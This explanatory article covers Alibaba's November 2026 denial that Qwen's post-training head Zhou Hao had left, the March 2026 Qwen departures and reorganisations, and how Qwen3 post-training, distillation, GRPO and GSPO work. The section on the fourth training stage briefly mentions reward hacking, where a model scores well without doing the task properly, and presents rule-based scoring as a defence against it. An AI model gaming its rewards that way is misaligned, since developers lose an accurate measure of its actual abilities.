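# Alibaba's denial that Qwen's post-training chief Zhou Hao had left (November 2026)

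## What happened on 27 November 2026?

On Friday 27 November 2026, the team that builds Qwen, a family of AI models from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, denied that its head of post-training, Zhou Hao, had left the company. An online account had published an article making that claim the same day. The team accused the account of inventing the story and said it would sue.

### Qwen, post-training and self-media

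Qwen (千问, Qianwen) is Alibaba's family of large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can then write, answer questions, produce code and carry out tasks with software tools. Alibaba releases many of them with downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can run and adapt the models. *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), a profile of Qwen's new head by the Chinese business outlet Zimubang (字母榜), reported 3 billion downloads, more than 460 open models and 300,000 further models that other developers had derived from them, and on those figures ranked Qwen first in the world among open model families. Zimubang was less impressed with the flagship of the time, Qwen 3.8 Max, which ranked first on one index of agent tasks but only seventh on the same compiler's general intelligence index. Its successor, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November,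 eleven days before the denial.

Qwen's leader, Lin Junyang, left abruptly in March 2026, and Zhou Jingren (a different person from Zhou Hao) stood in for him while also serving as chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business. In June Alibaba folded its main model division into a new one, Token Foundry, which reports directly to the group's chief executive, Wu Yongming. Zhou Jingren became chief scientist. *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026), a commentary on the reshuffle by 正见TrueView, treats the new post as a grander title with less operational power. Liu Dayiheng, previously in charge of pre-training, took over as Qwen's head in September. After these changes, readers in late November had some reason to find another departure believable.

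Developers build models like these in two stages. Pre-training comes first and is the larger. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments likelier. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal but is awkward to use. Given a request to translate a letter, it may add another sentence to the request, because that is one way such a text could continue. In post-training, developers typically train this raw model on worked examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers likelier. This teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems, use tools and refuse what its developer wants it to refuse. The head of post-training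 therefore has a lot of influence over how the finished product behaves. 凤凰网科技's *Qwen后训练负责人周浩离职？千问官方辟谣* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese portal Phoenix, said the rumour drew attention because the stability of the post-training team directly affects how well the models perform.

The article came from a self-media account (自媒体, *zimeiti*), a term for individuals and small firms that publish through accounts on Chinese online platforms without belonging to the licensed news media. The newspaper National Business Daily, by contrast, prints its internet news licence number at the foot of its website. In practice, the two kinds of media often mix. One early report of Qwen's denial reached Phoenix's site through Dafeng Hao, the portal's own self-media platform, under a notice that users upload the content and Phoenix only stores it. "Self-media" describes who publishes and under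 what rules. Many such accounts carry accurate news, so the label alone is a poor reason to dismiss a story.

### The article

The account is called Top华人科创社 (Top Huaren Kechuang She), which roughly means "Top Chinese Sci-Tech Society". *Huaren* are people of Chinese descent, *kechuang* is short for innovation in science and technology, and *she* is a society or an agency. The account's article was titled 《Qwen后训练负责人周浩离职》 ("Qwen post-training head Zhou Hao leaves").

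The title presents the departure as a fact. Chinese technology headlines often mark unconfirmed personnel news with a phrase such as 消息称 ("reports say"). *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (杨, 2026) used that phrase in September when it reported, correctly, that Liu Dayiheng would take over Qwen. It also gave its source, the published agenda of Alibaba's annual cloud conference.

It is unknown whether the November article had comparable support. Nine outlets that reported the denial did not quote the article's body. Their reports give no date for Zhou Hao's supposed departure, no new employer and no source inside Alibaba. The author may have cited someone or only repeated hearsay. The outlets also did not report who runs the account or whether the article is still online.

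Outsiders have only a headline to weigh against Alibaba's flat denial. A named source or a document would give the rumour more weight.

### The denial

The technology site IT Home (IT之家) posted the earliest known report of the denial, *阿里千问澄清后训练负责人周浩离职传闻，将起诉造谣自媒体* (2026), at 13:41 Beijing time. National Business Daily followed at 13:56, Phoenix at 13:59 and the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily at 14:03, and by mid-afternoon the story had reached most of the Chinese business press. TechNode published an English version, *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026), at 21:48.

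No outlet reported what time the article appeared, but *千问辟谣：周昊离职不实！* (叶, 2026), the National Business Daily item, dates it to 27 November, as does Phoenix. The team therefore answered in less than fourteen hours, and possibly much less. The speed is only weak evidence that the article was false. A team can find out in minutes whether a colleague still works there and so deny a false story quickly, but a company trying to contain a true story would also hurry.

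All nine reports cover the denial, so many readers probably learned of the rumour and its rebuttal at the same time. The number of reports adds little to the denial's credibility, because they all go back to one statement. TechNode credited another Chinese site, MyDrivers. *千问辟谣：后训练负责人周昊离职不实* (黄, 2026), from the financial paper STAR Market Daily, matches almost word for word an item with the same title that the business site TMTPost had published about an hour earlier (钛媒体, 2026). Three of the nine reports name a reporter, but they too only relay the company's position. None of the outlets reported having spoken to Zhou Hao, his colleagues or the people behind the account.

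The fullest wording is in 东方财富网's *阿里千问辟谣Qwen后训练负责人离职* (2026), the financial portal Eastmoney's copy of the Southern Metropolis Daily report. The statement is short. In it the Qwen team made four points:

- The story of the departure is 纯属造谣, "pure rumour-mongering".
- The account invented the facts and even got the man's name wrong.
- "We" will sue to hold the account legally responsible.
- Untrue information and rumours about the Qwen team have kept appearing of late, and "we" will pursue the legal responsibility of those involved.

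Phoenix's version is nearly identical and adds the account's name and the article's title. IT Home wrote that the article lacked basic fact-checking, in a passage that otherwise summarises the statement. This is probably IT Home's own comment rather than the team's, because neither Southern Metropolis Daily's quotation nor Phoenix's close paraphrase contains it.

### The wrong character

The article gave Zhou Hao's name as 周浩 instead of 周昊, an error that the team made much of but that doesn't show in English. Both names are romanized as Zhou Hao and sound the same in Mandarin, including the tone. The surname is the same, but the given names are different characters. 浩 has the sign for water on its left and means vast, like a great expanse of water, while 昊 has the sign for sun above the sign for sky and means the wide heavens. The difference is greater than that between Stephen and Steven,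 because the two characters look nothing alike and no Chinese reader would take one for a variant spelling of the other.

The mistake is easy to make because most people type Chinese by entering the sound and choosing from a list of characters, and a list for *zhou hao* will offer several plausible names. Zhou Hao previously did AI research at Meta and Google DeepMind, and TechNode noted that the technical report on Google's Gemini 1.0 lists him as a co-lead of work on factual accuracy. Such publications print names in Latin letters, so a Chinese writer who knew him from them would have to look up the right character or guess.

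The author did not check the name against a reliable Chinese source, and someone who skips that step may well have skipped others. The error counts against the article, but it is not evidence that Zhou Hao stayed. A true tip can lead to the same mistake, because someone who hears a name over the telephone has to work out which character to write. If anything, the error makes it less likely that the author copied the name from an internal notice or a staff directory, which would have had the correct character. It does little to show whether the story was made up or overheard.

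The team combined two claims when it said, "Not only did they invent the facts, they even got the name wrong." Only the team's word supports the claim that the facts were invented. The line is persuasive because readers can verify that the name was wrong and are then inclined to believe the rest.

### What the team denied, and what it left open

The team denied that Zhou Hao had left his job (离职, *lizhi*). In the quoted text, it did not add that he is at work, remains in charge of post-training or intends to stay, though some of this is implied. By correcting the name, the team accepted that the article was about a real person in a real post, and Phoenix reasonably concluded in its summary that Qwen's head of post-training is named 周昊.

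The denial could be true even if Zhou Hao had resigned and was working out his notice, was talking to another employer, or was about to change roles within Alibaba. There is no evidence for any of these, and companies seldom comment on such matters. Even if the denial was accurate on 27 November, it doesn't establish whether he would still be in the job the following spring.

The denial deserves real weight on the narrow question of whether Zhou had already left, even though the team had an obvious interest in making it. The team is in a position to know, and it answered flatly, without phrases like "normal personnel changes" or "no comment on individuals" that leave a company room to change its account. A false denial would also be hard to keep up, because senior researchers who leave tend to reappear elsewhere, and the company would be threatening to go to court over something it had lied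 about.

The team said that it *will* sue, and 鞭牛士's *阿里千问辟谣：周昊离职不实，将起诉涉事自媒体* (2026), a report on the portal China.com, also puts the lawsuit in the future tense. Announcing a lawsuit is easy, but filing one means submitting a complaint to a court, with a plaintiff, a defendant and some evidence. The statement supplies little of this. Its "we" is the Qwen team, a group of employees working under a brand, so the plaintiff would presumably have to be an Alibaba company or Zhou Hao himself. The defendant is so far identified only by an account name, and the plaintiff would need to establish who operates the account. Chinese defamation and competition law would determine what the plaintiff then has to prove.

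The team said it would sue (起诉) the account. For anyone else who spreads untrue information about the team, it promised only to "pursue legal responsibility in accordance with the law" (依法追究法律责任), a stock phrase that commits a company to no particular step. *千问辟谣：周昊离职不实* (陈, 2026), a report by the financial news outlet Yicai, includes the stock phrase but omits the promise to sue, which makes the threat vaguer than the one the team made.

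The team's general warning gave no examples of false reports, although Alibaba had denied other personnel stories that year, including a rumour in June that Zhou Jingren was leaving. "Those involved" could be almost anyone who writes about the team. A warning this broad may discourage people who invent stories, but it may equally discourage people with accurate information about a team whose leadership changes have been real news. An outsider cannot tell which effect is larger.

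### After the denial

As of 5 December 2026, there were no published reports that Alibaba or Zhou Hao had filed a case, or that the account had replied, whether to correct, apologise for or defend its story. TechNode's item from the evening of 27 November appears to be the last news coverage of the affair.

The lack of a reported case after eight days does not yet suggest that the threat was empty, though it would start to after several months. Lawyers need time to identify the operator and preserve a copy of the article, and courts do not always publicise a complaint when it arrives. The account's silence is also hard to interpret, because an operator facing a lawsuit has good reason to say nothing whether or not the story was invented.

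Zhou Hao has made no reported statement, though one from him would do more to settle the matter than any further comment from Alibaba. When Lin Junyang left in March, he announced it himself in a public farewell that Zimubang rendered as "goodbye, my beloved Qwen". The lack of a similar message from Zhou Hao fits the team's account, but he could have left without announcing it.

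## How did Zhou Hao come to lead Qwen's post-training?

Zhou Hao joined Alibaba from Google DeepMind in January 2026. In early March, Qwen's head of post-training, Yu Bowen, left in the same week as the team's technical lead, Lin Junyang. Several news outlets named Zhou Hao as Yu Bowen's successor. Qwen's staff were openly questioning Zhou Hao's arrival at the time. There is no known public notice of his appointment, and it is unclear when he took charge.

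### Before Alibaba

Press accounts of Zhou's career rest largely on his LinkedIn profile. Cheng Zi's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English adaptation of a report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, lists a bachelor's degree from the University of Science and Technology of China, a doctorate from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, three years at Meta and about four at Google DeepMind. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* (2026), a newsletter's translation of reports by 36Kr and the business outlet LatePost, dates the doctorate to 2019. This is consistent with the two jobs, which would together run from 2019 to about early 2026. But Google formed Google DeepMind only in April 2023, so he presumably spent the first part of those four years in one of its predecessors or elsewhere at Google.

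Zhou's doctorate probably appears in an independent record. *Hao Zhou*, an entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's public database of doctorates and their supervisors, lists a 2019 Wisconsin-Madison graduate who wrote a statistics dissertation under Grace Wahba. The dissertation was on kernel methods, which make predictions from the similarity between pairs of data points. The name, university and year match, but the entry gives no later employer, so it could in principle belong to someone else.

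*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Gemini 1.0 by Anil, Borgeaud, Alayrac and colleagues, lists Zhou Hao as a co-lead for factual accuracy in the Gemini app, Google's chatbot. The report defines a lead as someone responsible for a sub-team throughout the project, so the role involved management. He shared the title with Fabian Güra and Xinying Song, and two other co-leads combined factual accuracy with other duties. Slav Petrov led Gemini's post-training as a whole. The report describes the models in the app as post-trained variants of Gemini, so Zhou Hao's work there was close to the job he later took at Alibaba, but at a lower level.

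A search for papers by "Hao Zhou" of Google returns work by at least two people. Google DeepMind has employed another Hao Zhou, who, according to his personal website, took his first degree at the same Chinese university and also received a doctorate in 2019. His doctorate is from the University of Maryland, however, and the papers he lists are on computer vision. The factuality credit fits the man at Alibaba better, because LatePost found Gemini 1.0 among the projects on the Alibaba researcher's LinkedIn profile.

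The profile is the only source for Zhou's later years at Google. As Geopolitechs relayed it, he was a key contributor to Gemini 3.0, AI Mode (Google's conversational search) and Deep Research (a tool that searches the web and writes reports), and he led work on multi-step reinforcement learning for Gemini 3.0. In this kind of training, the model takes a series of actions, such as running a search, reading the results and running code, before it receives a score. Cheng Zi wrote more cautiously that Zhou "worked on" such systems. If the profile is accurate, it explains much of why Alibaba wanted him, because companies were by then selling models largely on their ability to carry out long tasks, and few people had trained a leading model to do so.

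An insider told 36Kr that Zhou Hao briefly joined Quark, Alibaba's search and AI assistant app, in January 2026 and then transferred to Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba Cloud research unit that housed Qwen. He reported directly to the lab's head, Zhou Jingren.

### The plan to split the team

Under Lin Junyang, Qwen had become almost a complete AI lab within Alibaba's larger Tongyi Lab. It had its own pre-training and post-training teams and, from mid-2025, its own infrastructure team, which took over work from a platform group at Alibaba Cloud. It built models for language, code, images and speech, and some of this duplicated the work of other Tongyi teams. For example, Qwen made an image generator although the lab already had a team for that, Wanxiang.

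Early in 2026 the lab's management planned to break up this structure. LatePost described a move from a vertical arrangement, in which one team takes a model through every stage, to a horizontal one, with separate teams for pre-training, post-training, text, multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and other functions. 36Kr added that the lab would merge the separated groups with its existing teams. Everyone would remain in Tongyi Lab, but Lin Junyang would manage much less of it.

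The plan went against what he had argued for a year, that the pre-training, post-training and infrastructure teams should work more closely together. One reasonable argument for this is that a weakness that shows up in post-training, say in mathematics, often comes from the pre-training data used months earlier, and the two groups can trace it more easily if they share a manager and a schedule. On the other hand, specialised teams avoid duplicating work and let a lab move scarce researchers and chips between projects more freely. Among Alibaba's rivals, ByteDance organised its main Doubao models by training stage, while Tencent had recently put model training and infrastructure under one person, according to LatePost.

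The plan also changed the post-training head's place in the organization. Yu Bowen ran post-training within Lin Junyang's team. Under the new structure, the head of post-training would be a peer of the other functional heads and report to Zhou Jingren, as Zhou Hao already did.

### The resignations

Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding models, left for Meta in January, before the crisis. He was the first senior person to leave that year. Lin Junyang took over his work and was still advertising for coding researchers in the last week of February.

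Lin Junyang then resigned on the afternoon of 3 March, according to LatePost, whose report TechNode (2026) summarised in English. He announced it on X at eleven minutes past midnight. Colleagues told LatePost that his resignation surprised them. The Qwen team had released a set of small models only on 2 March, which Elon Musk publicly praised. Lin was 32 and had recently become the youngest person at Alibaba to reach P10, one of its highest technical grades.

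Yu Bowen left at almost the same moment, but sources disagree about the day:

- Zhang (2026), in *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three*, a report for the financial outlet Yicai, gave 2 March.
- Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, also for Yicai, wrote two days later that he announced his departure on the day Lin Junyang resigned, which would be 3 or 4 March depending on whether one counts the letter or the public post.
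- Caixin (2026), a business magazine, gave Wednesday 4 March.
- China Daily, a state-run newspaper, placed his exit shortly after Lin Junyang's announcement, which also points to 4 March.

The earliest date, 2 March, is probably a mistake. No other outlet gave it, and it doesn't fit Yicai's own later report. The difference matters a little, because a resignation on 2 March would mean that Yu Bowen resigned before his boss. On the later dates, the two could have acted together, or Yu Bowen could have reacted to the news. The dates may also differ partly because a person can give notice, tell colleagues and leave on different days.

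All three men had joined Alibaba straight from university and had worked on Qwen since its early versions. Yu Bowen joined in 2022 with a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through Alibaba Star, a recruitment scheme for outstanding graduates. Zhou Hao, who had spent his whole career at American companies, was therefore in line to take over a team whose leaders had built their careers together at Alibaba.

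### The meeting of 4 March

Around midday on 4 March, about twelve hours after Lin Junyang's post, Tongyi Lab called an emergency all-staff meeting. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), attended in person, along with Zhou Jingren and the head of personnel, Jiang Fang. 36Kr obtained an account of what they said, and the English versions by Cheng Zi and Geopolitechs agree on the main points.

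Liu Dayiheng, a senior Qwen researcher, asked questions on behalf of the team about the restructuring, the future direction of the models, the allocation of resources and Zhou Hao's arrival. No published account gives the exact wording of the question about Zhou Hao or the answer. Some people had speculated that he would take over Lin Junyang's whole team, so staff may have wanted to know whether an outsider was about to become their boss. He had been in the lab for only weeks, and the reports don't mention any criticism of his work, so there is little basis for reading the question as a complaint about him personally.

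Both English versions call Liu Dayiheng the head of reinforcement learning, but this appears to be wrong. In September, DoNews, a Chinese technology site, recalled that LatePost had reported Liu was in charge of pre-training at the time. The English versions' agreement is weak evidence because both derive from the same 36Kr report. If Liu did lead reinforcement learning, he would be an interested party, because it is a large part of post-training and his group would presumably have come under Zhou Hao.

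Management told staff that Qwen was growing. Jiang Fang said the changes would bring in more talent and resources, and that newcomers inevitably change the shape of a team. She conceded, "We didn't communicate this organizational change well enough." The executives denied that internal politics played any part and called Qwen's main model the group's top priority.

The sharpest exchange was about computing power. Employees asked why outside customers, including start-ups building competing models, could easily buy capacity from Alibaba Cloud while Qwen's own researchers lacked enough and faced limits on hiring. Zhou Jingren acknowledged that resources were tight. He attributed the difference to historical reasons and said the company was working on a broader plan, without giving details.

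Lin Junyang's position was still unclear that afternoon. About an hour after the meeting began, he told colleagues in a post to his private network to carry on as planned, but didn't say whether he was coming back. Simon Willison, a British programmer with a widely read AI blog, judged from the early reports that everything was "still very much up in the air". On 5 March, Wu Yongming accepted the resignation in an email to staff. China Daily reported that the email kept Zhou Jingren in charge of Tongyi Lab and set up a support group, with Wu Yongming among its three coordinators, to direct resources from across Alibaba to model development. Lin Junyang's last day was 7 March, according to a summary attached to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026). That summary is machine-generated and gets the year of his resignation wrong in two places, so the exact day may also be wrong.

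### Why Lin Junyang left

Neither Lin Junyang nor Alibaba gave a public explanation at first, and later explanations came mostly from anonymous sources. Their accounts overlap more than it seemed from the headlines.

The account closest to management's appeared in China Daily, where *Sources* (Cheng Yu, 2026) cited one person who said that Alibaba had reshuffled responsibilities because it was making Qwen a priority for the whole group. Another said that the company was expanding the team with more senior researchers, that Lin Junyang's role changed as a result, and that he declined the new role and resigned. LatePost's sources said that the plan would shrink Lin's responsibilities and break up the integrated team he had built. A reduced role is the best-supported explanation for his resignation, because sources friendly to the company and sources sympathetic to him both say that it came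 first.

Management described Lin Junyang's smaller role as a side effect of growth, but an insider who spoke to Lu saw it as part of Alibaba's habit of setting internal teams against each other. Chinese internet companies call this a "racehorse" system, in which several teams tackle the same important problem in different ways and the company backs whichever does best. By this account, Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, a former professor at Singapore Management University who joined Alibaba in February 2025 and moved to Tongyi Lab that September. Both reported to Zhou Jingren. The insider said that Hoi's results had been disappointing, and that Zhou Hao, another senior outsider who also reported directly to Zhou Jingren, was a candidate for the next competition.

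Lu's account rests on one anonymous source, but LatePost also reported that Qwen's work overlapped with that of a team under Xu Zhuhong, which is Hoi's Chinese name. Both were building models to control robots. This doesn't show that Alibaba created the overlap to make the teams compete, and LatePost attributed it mainly to Qwen's expansion into other teams' territory. If so, the split could have been an attempt to end duplication rather than encourage it.

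Dissatisfaction with Qwen's results may also have played a role. LatePost heard that some executives considered Qwen 3.5, released at the Lunar New Year in February, a "half-finished product". Some people at Alibaba also doubted the value of giving models away when the company wanted to sell access to them. Qwen's researchers, for their part, complained that they were competing with far fewer resources. Cheng Zi put the core Qwen team at slightly more than 100 people, compared with a reported total of nearly 2,000 at Seed, the ByteDance division that trains its main models. Zhou Jingren's admission at the meeting makes the shortage of computing power credible. But the shortage had lasted for years, so it explains the bad mood in the team better than why Lin Junyang resigned that week.

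None of these accounts describes Zhou Hao pushing anyone out. Alibaba hired him about two months before the resignations, and he was in the lab while management was planning the split. His presence probably made the plan seem more real to the people it affected, because Alibaba now had someone available to run post-training as a separate function.

### Successor, or one candidate among several

Reports in the first week of March differed on what job Zhou Hao had. LatePost wrote on 4 March that he would take over from Yu Bowen, and Zhang repeated this the same day. KrASIA's *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen* went further on 5 March, saying that Alibaba had recruited him to replace Yu Bowen as head of post-training. It also wrongly places the hire after Lin Junyang's departure. Zhou had arrived in January, when Yu Bowen still had the job. Alibaba may have intended from the start to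 give him post-training, but the timing alone does not show it.

36Kr reported more cautiously that Zhou Hao's formal role and place in the hierarchy were still under discussion, although many employees expected him to lead post-training. This is not entirely consistent with its statement that he reported directly to Zhou Jingren. Perhaps that was the arrangement at the time, and the discussion was about what would replace it.

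A further complication is that, according to LatePost, Liu Dayiheng looked after post-training and the coding team as well as running pre-training after Lin Junyang left. DoNews recalled this description in its September report. The Chinese verb used for the post-training role, 代管 (*daiguan*), means to manage something on another's behalf and implies a temporary arrangement.

The simplest way to reconcile these reports is that management had chosen Zhou Hao, or was leaning towards him, but let an established insider hold the team together until tempers cooled. That would have been a sensible precaution, because the team had just lost its two most senior leaders and had questioned Zhou's arrival in front of the chief executive. Alternatively, the early reports of his succession may have been premature, and Alibaba may have chosen him only later. Either way, he may not have been running post-training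 in March, though many English-language readers would have assumed he was.

Zhou had the job by November. In its denial, as quoted by Phoenix, the Qwen team corrected his name but not his title. He therefore took over between March and November, but no more precise date has been published.

### Three reorganisations and a new boss

The people above him changed repeatedly in the meantime. In June, Southern Metropolis Daily listed the year's reorganisations when it reported Alibaba's denial that Zhou Jingren was resigning. The table combines its chronology with earlier and later reports.

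| Date in 2026 | Change at Alibaba | Who was above Qwen's post-training team |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Lin Junyang leaves; Qwen stays in Tongyi Lab | Zhou Jingren, as head of the lab and temporary head of Qwen |
| 16 March | Tongyi Lab and four other AI units form a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub | Zhou Jingren, now within a group that Wu Yongming runs directly |
| 8 April | Tongyi Lab becomes a full business unit for large models | Zhou Jingren, who gives up his post as the cloud business's technology chief |
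| 8 June | The unit merges with another laboratory, Future Life Lab, to form Token Foundry | Wu Yongming; no report names a manager between him and the Qwen team |
| September | Liu Dayiheng becomes head of Qwen's language models | Liu Dayiheng, presumably |

The changes brought model development closer to the chief executive. In early March it was part of the cloud business, whose main interest is selling computing power. After 16 March Wu Yongming was directly responsible for it, alongside the consumer Qwen app and the business that sells access to models. The April changes also created a technology committee for the whole group, with Wu Yongming as chairman and Zhou Jingren as chief AI architect. This broadly matched the executives' promise at the March meeting that the group would coordinate models and infrastructure centrally. The changes do not show whether the researchers received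 more chips as a result.

The June change was the important one for Zhou Hao because it removed Zhou Jingren, whom he had reported to since moving to Tongyi Lab, from day-to-day control of the models. As chief scientist, Zhou Jingren went to found a research institute for longer-term work. For the next three months, it was not publicly clear who led Qwen.

Liu Dayiheng's appointment resolved that. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* attributed the news to two employees, who said the appointment had made the team's leadership clearer after the year's reorganisations. That report and the published conference agenda make his promotion better documented than Zhou Hao's. Liu holds a doctorate in computer science from Sichuan University, joined Alibaba in 2021 and is named on the technical reports of most major Qwen models. Alibaba had hired prominent researchers from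 outside, then gave the top position to someone who had worked on Qwen nearly from the beginning.

No outlet has reported that Zhou Hao answers to Liu Dayiheng, but a head of post-training would normally answer to a head of language models. If Zhou does, his manager is now the man who conveyed the staff's questions about his arrival in March and then ran the team Zhou would later lead for a while. That history could cause friction, or the two may have settled their responsibilities long before November. No outlet has reported how they get along. The arrangement would also put the pre-training and post-training of Qwen's language models back under one leader, which is close to what Lin Junyang had wanted.

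## What does a head of post-training do, and did losing the last one slow Qwen down?

The head of post-training decides what further training a pre-trained model gets, how to score its answers and when it is good enough to release. Yu Bowen, who held that job at Qwen, left in March 2026, and one investor expected that month's departures to set the models back by at least six months. Later releases show no delay of that size. In August, Qwen's flagship was closer to its strongest Chinese rival than it had been in January. Nobody can tell whether the flagship would have been better if Yu and the colleagues who left had stayed.

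### Four stages of training

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public description of Qwen's post-training. Yu Bowen was one of its core contributors. The Qwen team put its two largest Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 235 billion weights, through four stages of post-training.

The team began with worked examples of long reasoning. It collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of tests. It used an older Qwen model to filter out problems that were hard to check and those the older model could already solve without reasoning step by step. Another model, QwQ-32B, then generated several solutions to each remaining problem, and human annotators stepped in where it kept failing. The team threw out solutions that reached the wrong answer, repeated themselves, relied on guessing, or mixed languages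 inappropriately. It kept this stage short because the examples only had to teach the new model the habit of reasoning, and the team wanted to leave it room to improve by trial and error afterwards.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model learned by trial and error on problems that a program can check. The team chose just 3,995 problems, and the model attempted each one many times. The problems had to be new to the model, solvable by it, as hard as possible and spread over many subjects. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

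The resulting model reasoned at length about everything, which is slow and expensive when someone only wants a sentence translated. In the third stage, the team taught it to answer quickly as well by training it on a mixture of reasoned solutions it had written itself and direct answers to a wide range of requests, including translation, creative writing and role-play. Users could then switch reasoning on or off. The model could also answer from its partial reasoning if software interrupted it at a set length, although nobody had trained it directly to do so. This let customers limit how much reasoning they paid for.

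The fourth stage was reinforcement learning again, but on more than 20 kinds of task, among them following instructions, keeping to a format, using software tools and writing in a style people like. Few of these have a single correct answer, so the team scored them in three ways:

- Fixed rules checked things like format. These are precise, and the team considered them a good defence against reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.
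- A language model compared the answer with a reference answer, which allowed for different wordings.
- Where there was no reference answer, a reward model, trained on people's choices between answers, gave a score.

Yang and colleagues tested the 32-billion-weight model after each of the last three stages. The table shows some of its scores with reasoning switched on.

| Test | After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | After merging the two modes | After general reinforcement learning |
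|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Qwen's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Recognising false premises (Qwen's own test) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The last two stages made the model much better at doing what users ask and slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming. The team suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss to get a more versatile model. Outsiders can't easily check the results on Qwen's own tests, but the model gained 12 points on IFEval, which is public.

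### Passing the results on to smaller models

The team used distillation for its six smaller models instead of repeating all four stages. Distillation means training a small model on the output of a large one. The small model first learned from answers the large model had written. It then wrote its own answers, and the training moved its probabilities for each next token (the fragment of text a model writes at each step) towards the large model's.

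The team compared this with reinforcement learning by taking one 8-billion-weight model that had completed the first part of distillation and continuing its training in two ways. The model started at 55.0 on the 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU hours, a GPU being the kind of chip that runs AI training. The second part of distillation instead raised it to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth as many. The comparison covered only mathematics and programming.

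Distillation also raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. Reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but distillation from the larger model had enabled it to solve some new ones.

Distillation probably takes less compute because the large model corrects every token, while reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole answer. But distillation needs a strong large model to copy from, so the quality of the flagship's post-training affects most of the family, including the small models that many outside developers download.

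### How a score changes the model

For the second stage, the Qwen team used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues had introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the algorithm judges each one against the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group's mean score) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Three are right and score 1, and five are wrong and score 0. The mean is 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean, is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.484. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about −0.77. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less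 likely. The positive and negative advantages balance, since 3 × 1.29 is about the same as 5 × 0.77.

If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is about +2.65 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.38, so a rare success gets a lot of weight. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is why the team looked for problems that were hard but within the model's ability. Problems that suit a model at the start of training can become too easy for it later.

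The next step caused problems. Generating answers takes a lot of computing power, so developers produce a large batch and use it for several updates to the model. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the version that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this by comparing each token's probability under the two versions. If the updated model is 1.1 times as likely to write a token as the old one was, that token counts 1.1 times as much.

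Zheng, Liu and colleagues argued in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) that this correction is unsound, because this kind of weighting relies on averaging over many samples and here there is only one token at each position. The correction therefore adds noise, which builds up over long answers. The team found that the model's performance could then collapse, often irreversibly, even if they went back to an earlier copy of the model and carefully changed the settings.

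The problem was worse in mixture-of-experts models, which include most of Qwen's flagships. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token (8 of 128 in the largest Qwen3 model). In a smaller Qwen3 model with 48 layers, the team found that each update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer. A token's probability could jump just because different experts were now calculating it. The team had previously dealt with this by recording which experts the old model used and making the new one use them too, but that took extra memory and communication between chips.

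Its new algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), keeps the advantage calculation and replaces the token-by-token correction with a single ratio for the whole answer:

s = (p_new ÷ p_old)^(1/n)

Here p_old is the probability that the old model gave to the complete answer, p_new is the updated model's probability for it, and n is the number of tokens. Taking the nth root turns the ratio into an average change per token, so that long and short answers are comparable. The score belongs to the whole answer, and now the correction does too. Training then tries to maximise the average, over the group, of

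the smaller of s × advantage and s* × advantage

where s* is s after the algorithm has cut it off at fixed limits slightly below and above 1. The cut-off stops the model from moving too far on the strength of old answers. In the team's experiments, the limits were 0.9997 and 1.0004. They look extremely tight, but they apply to an average per token. With an answer of 1,000 tokens, the algorithm stops reinforcing a good answer once the updated model is about 1.49 times as likely to write it as the old model was (1.0004 multiplied by itself 1,000 times).

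In the team's tests, GSPO trained stably without the recorded experts and scored better than GRPO for the same amount of computing. It did so even though its cut-off excluded roughly a hundred times as many tokens from training, and the team took this as a sign that much of what GRPO learned from was noise. The team was testing its own invention, on one model of moderate size, but wrote that it had carefully tuned GRPO's limits to make the comparison fair.

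Other researchers have since accepted much of the argument. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on a related method, also attributes instability to the mismatch between scores for whole answers and corrections for single tokens. *PIGEONS* (2026), a system that describes long videos, still used GSPO in October 2026.

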